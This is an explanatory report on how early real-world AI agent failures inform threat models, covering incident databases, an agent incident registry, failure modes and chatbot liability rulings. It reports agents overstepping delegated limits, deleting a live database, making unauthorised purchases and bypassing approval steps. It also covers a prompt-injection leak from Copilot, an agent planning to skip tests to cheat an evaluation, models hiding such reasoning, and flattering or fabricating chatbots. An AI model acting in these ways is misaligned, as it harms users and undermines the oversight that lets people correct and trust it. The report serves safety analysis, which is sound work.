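# Early real-world AI agent failures as evidence for threat models

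## What counts as an AI agent failure, and how can one inform a threat model?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. Companies have offered the public chatbots and agents of this kind since 2022, and some of their failures are on public record. Some promised customers things that the owner had never authorised. Others leaked private data, followed instructions that strangers had planted, or destroyed files, and in 2026 agents under test attacked real organisations. Developers and regulators study such cases to repair the products and to learn what more capable systems might do. Using the cases as evidence about future systems requires care, because a mistake caused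 by a model's weakness may disappear with the next model, but one caused by giving an agent the wrong password could happen with any model.

### From answers to actions

A chatbot that only returns text does harm when someone believes its errors, as a passenger did with the refund rules that Air Canada's website chatbot gave him. An agent can also do harm directly, through its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The model writes a command that names a tool and what to do with it. The software around the model, called scaffolding, runs the command and returns the result as text. This loop repeats until the model signals that the job is done or runs out of turns. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an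 agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

How far the effects of such an error spread depends on two properties of the deployment. An agent's permissions are the accounts, credentials and tools it can use, whatever its task. Its autonomy is how much it does between human interventions. Neither is determined by how capable the model is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first. It grades permitted autonomy in five levels. The important step is from the second, where the agent advises and people carry out the work, to the third, where its errors become unwanted actions. A programmer can undo an agent's change to stored code, but nobody can take back a command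 to a chemical plant, so whether these actions are reversible depends on the setting.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy, from one where the user operates it to one where the user only watches. The agent's model and tools stay the same at every level.

Anthropic's usage data point the same way. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without a jump at each model release. Newer users let the agent work without approving its steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some of the smoothness could come from people switching to new models gradually, so the data don't rule out improved capability as a cause of the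 longer runs. But users also seem to trust the agent more as they become familiar with it.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's list of security flaws in applications that use language models, attributes damaging actions to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy, regardless of what made the model malfunction. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 695 documented incidents, and add that a better model may not fix a failure caused by the agent's configuration. They compared different incidents, sorted into low and high autonomy, but did not test the same model at both levels, so their evidence supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

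### Incidents and threat models

Official definitions of an AI incident differ mostly over whether harm must have occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) limits the word to events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same split in law. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

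The wide sense of "incident" is more useful for learning about future systems. It covers any documented event in which an AI system's use caused harm or exposed a weakness that could cause it. This sense is safe to use only if one separates realised harm, which a real person or organisation suffered, from a demonstrated weakness, which is a failure that a researcher showed to be possible but that has no known victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 events, includes an example of each. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database, which is realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. Kumar and colleagues found no record of a customer who lost anything that way, and class the event as demonstrated.

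A threat model states what could cause harm, by what route, with what abilities and access, and what might prevent it. The term comes from computer security, where there is usually an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) objects to the term because some AI risks have no threat actor, and uses "risk pathways" instead. The objection is fair, but the same parts apply with or without an attacker. Suppose a firm gives an agent free access to its office manager's mailbox to sort messages and answer routine enquiries. A stranger might try a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The agent might also do harm without an attacker.

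| Part of the threat model | A stranger wants the payroll file | The manager wants a tidy inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Anyone who can email the firm | A request that leaves "clutter" vague |
| Route | The agent treats text in an email as an instruction and sends the file out | The agent takes old contracts for clutter and deletes them |
| Abilities | Finding a file from a description, writing a reply | Sorting thousands of messages without a pause |
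| Access | Reading the whole mailbox, sending to any address | Deleting for good |
| Safeguards | The manager approves mail to new addresses | A backup that the agent cannot reach |

Each row of a threat model in this form is a claim that can be checked against an incident. If researchers get a comparable assistant to leak a file in a test, they show that the route is open and the model has the necessary abilities, but not whether a stranger would try it. If a real firm loses its contracts this way, every step in the chain has happened at least once and the safeguards have failed. A single loss cannot show how often this happens, because that also depends on how many agents had the same chance to fail and did not.

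*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes how an analyst can trace such a chain forward from a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do), or backward from the harm. Incidents suit the backward approach, and they may be most valuable when they reveal a chain that nobody had drawn. Google DeepMind built a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on the theory that severe harm would require a model with both stealth and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers drew up their own pathways and concluded that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm too. Records of damage by ordinary agents are relevant to that dispute, although the damage so far has been much less severe than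 the harm in question.

### Tracing a failure to its causes

News reports of an incident usually describe the outcome without making clear how it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses this with an approach used in aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a series of causes, from organisational habits to the final mistake. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

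System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, which is text the developer attaches to every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. That cause was easy to find. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

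Contextual factors are specific to a particular deployment. They include how clear the task is, which tools the agent has, and what information it receives. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. The order system limits the number of requests it accepts, so the agent sometimes gets no data back and gives poorer, generic advice, even though the model itself has not changed.

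Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In their example, a coding agent has to add card payments through Stripe to a web application. It might overlook part of the existing code and plan a duplicate, or miss that a subscription means charging the customer again next month. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out the code that handles errors. Ezell and colleagues use these psychological terms only to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming human-like thought behind them.

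An incident often has more than one kind of cause. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the scaffolding that failed to filter the text is a system factor. The two factors need different fixes, perhaps by different companies.

Telling the causes apart requires records that outsiders seldom see. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, which include the prompts, everything the agent read, its actions, and its reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before it answers). The investigator also needs system documentation that gives the exact model version and any recent changes, and records of what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what errors it returned. Serious cases also call for enough access to rerun the event. Reasoning traces can provide evidence about all three kinds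 of cause, though they do not always reflect the process that produced the action. Developers also don't keep all logs indefinitely. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with approved customers to store nothing.

In the Copilot email case, for example, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the model mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognized the difference and complied anyway.

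### Four causes, and what capability might do to each

That gap makes forecasting harder, because better comprehension would fix the first fault but perhaps not the second. To judge whether a failure will recur in stronger systems, one can ask whether the agent lacked some knowledge or skill, whether the permissions and design of the deployment allowed the harm, whether a hostile party caused it, and whether training had left the model with a tendency to reach its goal by any route that works. A rough way to answer is to imagine removing each of these factors in turn and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Often, more than one was necessary.

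The scheme has a precedent in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which divides the risks of advanced AI into four types: misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system causes harm unknowingly; and structural risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. The four questions differ from this division in two ways. First, they allow for agent incidents in which the user is innocent and the adversary may be a stranger who plants text. Second, they treat permissions as a cause in their own right, whereas Shah and colleagues treat careful deployment as a remedy for mistakes.

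Failures of knowledge and skill should decrease as models improve. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their remedies for mistakes, and they leave mistakes out of their plan because they trust ordinary safety engineering to handle them. That judgement is in tension with the later external review. People also give better models harder tasks. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The remaining mistakes may therefore occur on tasks with less human oversight.

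If a password grants an agent too much access, a better model doesn't change that. The model might notice that a database is the live one and stop, which would make failures rarer. But owners will probably grant broader permissions to a model they trust more, and then each failure could do greater damage. Excessive permissions can be expected to remain a cause of failures until somebody changes the deployment.

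The threat from hostile parties could grow or shrink as models become more capable. A more capable model may be better at telling a planted instruction from a genuine one, but it is also more useful to whoever hijacks it. Attackers also adapt, unlike accidental causes of failure such as a confusing file name. In discussing misuse, Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers.

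The trained tendency is the most likely of the four to survive or grow. Its clearest form is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning trace contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code. Finding such methods takes skill, so a more skilled model should find more of them unless training also removes the tendency. Removing it is difficult, and the same research found that penalising a model for reasoning about such tricks can lead it to hide them.

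All of these are expectations to be tested, and any of them could prove wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, provide one way to do it. They rebuild a reported incident offline, together with a control that lacks only the hazard the report blames, and run models several times in both. For the payroll attack, the control would hold an email with neutral text of equal length where the planted instruction had stood. If *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard, the quantity they estimate for each model is

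τ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where do(·) means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of merely observing it. A value above zero supports the report's account of the cause. Over 108 such replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% of runs without it.

Repeating the same replications on each new generation of models would show whether τ falls. A fall for failures caused by skill errors but not for those caused by permissions would fit the expectations, while a fall across all causes would count against them. Well-known incidents are awkward test items because developers may have trained their models to avoid them specifically. Someone also has to assign each incident a cause, and that judgment may be unreliable. An AI model that had helped settle the original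 labels reviewed 72 real-world cases again without seeing those labels, and it chose the same root cause in 55. That scheme has nine root causes, and a scheme with four might be easier to agree on, but disagreement on about a quarter of the labels is still substantial.

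## What do incident databases record, and what can they not show?

Four public projects record incidents involving AI systems of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. In 2026, two research teams also built collections that focus on agents. These collections can establish that a kind of failure has happened, but not how often it happens, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down.

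### How the general databases work

Human editors at the AI Incident Database attach each source document, such as a news article or a court filing, to a record of the event it describes, so an event with fifty articles still counts once. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to identify a specific event, an AI system and some harm or near harm before they create a new record. They must also judge that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't.

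These rules limit what we can learn about agents from the database. When a built-in safeguard works as designed, there is normally no incident to record. A security demonstration that harmed nobody normally doesn't count as an incident either, and the editors file it separately as an "issue". They also disregard marketing, and use the agent label only when a system carried out consequential steps through tools or permissions. The database also covers many other kinds of incident. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed incidents involving two police officers who had tracked women with licence-plate readers, a man who allegedly made fake sexual images, a knife attacker who had reportedly planned his crime with ChatGPT, and a transcription tool that had added false drug use to a patient's medical record.

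The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. Anyone can propose an entry through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC especially requests cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. The repository can therefore include an event because people objected to it, even if nobody lost anything.

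The OECD's monitor collects and classifies events mostly with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the most common label among them determines the event's category. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around 10 remain, though the same document elsewhere gives a daily average of 30. Articles can be added to an event for only four days, so a later report, such as news of a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate event. The editors of the AI Incident Database would instead add it to the original record.

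The MIT tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model reads the reports behind some 1,600 incidents and codes each incident for cause, type of risk and severity. The project has not yet completed a systematic validation, but its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models coded the same ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two experts scored only 0.31 on severity of harm. Claude Opus 4.6 later matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five coding schemes, but that level was low for severity, and the team had adjusted its instructions using the same ten incidents.

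Using several of these databases together gives less independent confirmation than one might expect. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) merged data from the OECD, AIAAIC and MIT into a collection of 9,705 articles. They note that all three sources rely on news media and define incidents differently.

### A registry for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record details that the general databases omit or leave optional, such as what triggered a failure and how independently the agent acted. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering 2022 to September 5, 2026. Each record has a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that supports the event. The team excluded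 another 52 leads from every count because they lacked such a source. A quotation shows only that somebody made a claim, so a record can still be wrong.

One person assigned or settled the labels. A second reviewer checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how well two independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on which events they collected and how they coded them. They supply the records and analysis code with the paper so that others can check both.

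The registry sorts events by how they became public, and separately notes whether a real person or organisation suffered harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: a flaw reported in a real product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
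| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Agents probably cause harm in fewer than the recorded 95% of accidents, because an accident usually becomes news when it does damage. People have little reason to write about an agent that almost deletes a database and then stops. Security researchers, by contrast, publish flaws so that vendors can fix them before anyone is harmed. The overall figure of 38% therefore mostly reflects how much each group publishes.

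A single prolific publisher can shift the percentage of records that involve harm, even if agents behave no differently. Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24%. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share to 31%.

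### The autonomy figures as a selection effect

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because only some kinds of event become public. It affects the apparent link between autonomy and harm in the registry's figures. Kumar and colleagues coded each event by the most independent action the system took in it. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

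However, the mix of records changes along the same scale. The table below regroups the registry's counts into "field records" (attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker) and "researchers' reports" (responsible disclosures and demonstrations).

| Autonomy in the event | Realised harm, all records | Field records as a share of all | Realised harm in field records | Realised harm in researchers' reports |
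|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 52 of 169 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 33 of 59 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

As autonomy increases, the share of records that come from the field rises almost in step with the share that involve harm. At every level of autonomy, most field records involve harm and hardly any researchers' reports do. The share involving harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems mainly because researchers wrote most of the reports about assistants, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems came from the field.

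The mix of records strongly affects the overall share that involved real harm. If the fully autonomous group had the same mix as the assistants, 7 field records to 76 researchers' reports, but kept its own share of harm within each kind, its overall share would fall from 54% to roughly 15%. Much of the remaining gap comes from two reports by researchers that involved real harm, one of them on an experiment that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. If neither had involved harm, the share would be about 8%, the same as for assistants.

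Kumar and colleagues make a more formal adjustment of this kind, called direct standardisation. For each autonomy group *a*, it takes the share of harm *r* within each disclosure type *c* and averages these shares with fixed weights *w*:

S(*a*) = Σ w(*c*) × r(*a*, *c*)

The weights are the proportions of the four disclosure types in the whole catalogue, about 23%, 19%, 41% and 18% in the order of the first table. The standardised shares are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from the least to the most autonomous systems, so they no longer rise steadily with autonomy. These figures cover all 487 records, which also include attacks on AI systems, cases where a person acted on an AI's output, and 44 records of non-generative machines such as self-driving vehicles, 43 of which involved realised harm. They are therefore not a corrected version of 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%. The standardised figure for approval-gated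 systems also depends on very few field records.

None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. Autonomy may affect how an event becomes public, since an agent that works alone for hours has more chances to do damage before a researcher finds the flaw. If so, comparing only events with the same disclosure type would remove part of autonomy's real effect along with the distortion. Finding out would require a count of the agents run at each level of autonomy, or a test of the same agent at several levels, and the registry contains neither.

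### Comparing the registry with tests and risk lists

The registry is better suited to showing what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent pairs 17 tools a user might call on with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the text a tool returns contains an attacker's instruction. The registry distinguishes 12 kinds of product or component where failures occur, but the benchmark's cases fall into only three: 434 resemble office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents.

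Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but the registry holds 92 failures without one. The agent itself acted in 82 of these, and somebody suffered harm in 77 of the 82. The recorded mechanisms include destructive commands and publishing material that nobody had asked the agent to publish. InjecAgent was built to test injection, so leaving out accidents isn't a flaw, but a developer who took a good score on it as evidence of general safety would have tested nothing about them. To cover accidents, a tester would have to give the agent ordinary work and vary the workload, the permissions, the starting conditions and the means of recovery. The tester can't use the number of records in a category to decide which of these to try first, because that number depends on publicity.

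Kumar and colleagues also matched their records to OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications, which is separate from its list for language-model applications. The ten include hijacking an agent's goal, unsafe use of a legitimate tool, abuse of identity or privileges, and agents that act harmfully outside their authorised scope. Of the 487 records, 451 fit at least one category. The other 36 are mostly failures of perception and planning in physical machines, which the list doesn't cover. About 350 records fit more than one category, so adding up the category totals counts many events more than once. The mapping is useful for finding similar cases but not for ranking the ten risks, partly because fixed rules assigned the categories for 175 of the records without an earlier human label to go on.

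### Twelve ways an interaction can fail

Wang and colleagues studied publicly recorded incidents from the perspective of people who use or encounter agents. They searched a June 2026 snapshot of 2,249 AIAAIC records and 1,505 AI Incident Database records for the names of 98 agent products, entries the databases had tagged as agentic, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the original news reports. They kept 695 after rejecting 135 because no real agent was involved, 52 because no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 because the harm did not arise between an agent and a person.

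The team then tested its search by screening a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the sample is representative, the search missed around 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all those that qualified in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is some evidence that the categories also cover the missed incidents, but it doesn't make the counts more reliable.

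The two databases also overlap little. Among 20 AIAAIC and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title, only 6 of the 30 distinct events (20%) appeared in both. The sample is small, and the comparison could miss a shared event if only one database used the word in its title. Still, a researcher who relied on either database alone would probably miss many incidents.

To build the categories, two of the researchers described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents. They grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, until 12 failure modes remained, several of which could apply to one incident. They also coded autonomy as low when a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high when the agent acted on its own between the points where a person was involved. Both then coded 139 incidents independently.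 Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes. These values are high and well above the MIT experts' agreement on severity, but the two coders had written the definitions together over many rounds, so outsiders might agree less.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
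|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does or reaches more than the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they face an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
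| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from its purpose over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 49 | 5 |
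| Overextended authority | Access given for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or reach a human doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |

Every failure mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, but in a different form. An undetected failure at low autonomy is typically an error in a document. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. At high autonomy, errors spread further before anyone checks. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications went online with the flaw. Similarly, when a chatbot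 misstates a fact about someone, its operator can in principle correct the statement, but an agent's action may have destroyed what is needed to repair the damage.

These figures cover a wide range of products because Wang and colleagues define an agent as any AI system that takes in information, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. Their corpus includes smart speakers, companion chatbots and a car's driver-assistance system, and 453 of the 695 incidents fall in the low-autonomy group. The other 242 are more relevant to agents that use tools.

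Wang and colleagues draw several lessons for design from these cases. Users often had few options between handing over a task and switching the whole product off. When Figma's design tool kept imitating Apple's weather app, the company disabled the feature for everyone. A prohibition in a user's prompt is only one more input to the model, and the agent can still take the prohibited action. An approval step can also fail if the agent bypasses it or if people approve everything by habit. Months of trouble-free use can increase the risk, because people stop supervising the agent.

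One of their conclusions goes beyond the evidence. They argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails, because all 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. But a mode can occur at both levels and still be far rarer at one of them. Of the 60 cases in which people had no time to intervene, 54 were at high autonomy, and an agent that had to wait for approval might well have avoided many of them. The authors decline to infer prevalence from the counts, and the same caution applies to this argument.

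The study's limitations also weaken its comparison of low and high autonomy. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. The researchers developed the modes from mostly low-autonomy cases, so it is less surprising that the high-autonomy cases needed no new category. The study also uses only two autonomy levels, which groups an agent whose user approves a plan in advance with one whose user reads a summary afterwards, although the first user could have stopped the agent before it acted.

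### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. That second number is the denominator, and neither study has it. Kumar and colleagues don't know how many times people ran the agents in their registry, and Wang and colleagues don't know how many people used the products in theirs. The number on top is incomplete as well. If *N* is the number of runs, *f* the fraction that fail and *d* the fraction of failures that somebody publicises and an editor records, then the number of records is

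C = N × f × d

and a database supplies only C.

The growth of the AI Incident Database does not show whether AI systems have become more dangerous. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted just over 750 incidents, and by June 2026 the database held 1,505. The total could have doubled because systems became more dangerous, more people used them, or journalists paid more attention. It could even have doubled while each system became safer, if use grew fast enough. Comparing two companies has the same problem, since the one with more recorded incidents may simply have more customers or a better programme for disclosing flaws.

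Percentages can also mislead, because each category's share depends on how many incidents fall into the others. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents that its tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. But incidents that involve generated images, video or voices have increased so much since 2022 that they now make up around half of the total. This increase would reduce every other category's share even if failures of skill had stayed as common as before or become more so. The decline is therefore not enough to show that these failures fade as models improve.

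The number of missing incidents cannot be reliably estimated from the overlap between databases. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Applied to the 20 and 16 entries with six in common, the same arithmetic gives 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents, of which the databases contain 30. But the method assumes that each catch is an independent random sample, and both databases draw on much the same press. An event that a company kept quiet has almost no chance of appearing in either. Kumar and colleagues reject such inferences for this reason, and note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, a model for their own, also disclaims any estimate of total frequency.

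Experimenters can measure a failure rate by running an agent a fixed number of times, as in the offline replications of reported incidents described earlier. That rate applies only to the test, in which the hazard is present. Estimating the rate for deployed agents also requires knowing how often they encounter the hazard, which again requires data about ordinary use.

### What mandatory reports and investigations would add

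*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described voluntary databases as relying mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers for data entry and inconsistent donations, and argued for regulated collection. The EU and California have since introduced duties to report incidents. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 can also apply to some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is harmed.

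Such duties could reveal events that a company would rather keep private, and the reports would come from the party that holds the logs. But according to TIME, only the most serious incidents meet the threshold. An unwanted purchase or a deleted folder of family photographs would almost certainly fall below it, and so would most near misses. These smaller events are useful for threat models because they can show how serious harm could happen before it does.

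Fuller reports of the incidents already on record would help at least as much. The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't show how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's level of tool access for any of them. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, neither of which records how autonomously an agent ran, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these facts, it is hard to tell whether excessive permissions caused an incident or the model made a mistake that any sensible configuration would have contained.

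METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has compiled its own catalogue of 44 incidents, has called for independent investigations of root causes. An investigator with the logs and tool records could fill many of these gaps, and would have less reason than the developer to prefer a flattering explanation. But because investigations start from failures, they can't show how many runs went well. Developers are best placed to publish that number. Anthropic has published the percentage of Claude Code sessions in which users let the agent work without approval, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of sessions and a search for unreported failures.

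## What happens when a chatbot makes a promise its owner never authorised?

Legal disputes can fill some of the gaps in incident databases, because both sides have reason to produce evidence and a court or tribunal has to decide what happened. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held companies responsible for what their website chatbots told the public about the companies' services. A Chinese court reached the opposite result for a general-purpose chatbot that had promised a user money. Other well-known cases, including one involving a shopping agent, never went to court.

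### The Air Canada decision

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, according to a screenshot quoted in part in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The answer also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, where Air Canada said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

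Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay. Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase of this argument. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument remarkable. He said the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

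Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline replied that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what he calculated the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give a difference of $670.88. Two slips in addition, of $10 each, seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

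The ruling compensated Moffatt for a loss rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise as a contract. The loss was about the same as the promised refund, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. But a customer who would have bought the ticket anyway loses nothing by believing in a discount that doesn't exist, and would have to claim the discount under contract law.

*Moffatt* is also weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, criticises the tribunal for saying little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, although it might have argued that it had tested the system carefully. Sookman also relays a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If that is right, a person probably wrote the incorrect rule, and the case belongs to an older line of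 law on automated systems. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a case in which a chatbot had invented medical qualifications. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025, when asked directly, the chatbot described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it produced two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. The website had never claimed that they had, though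 it did advertise the specialist qualifications of other doctors at the company.

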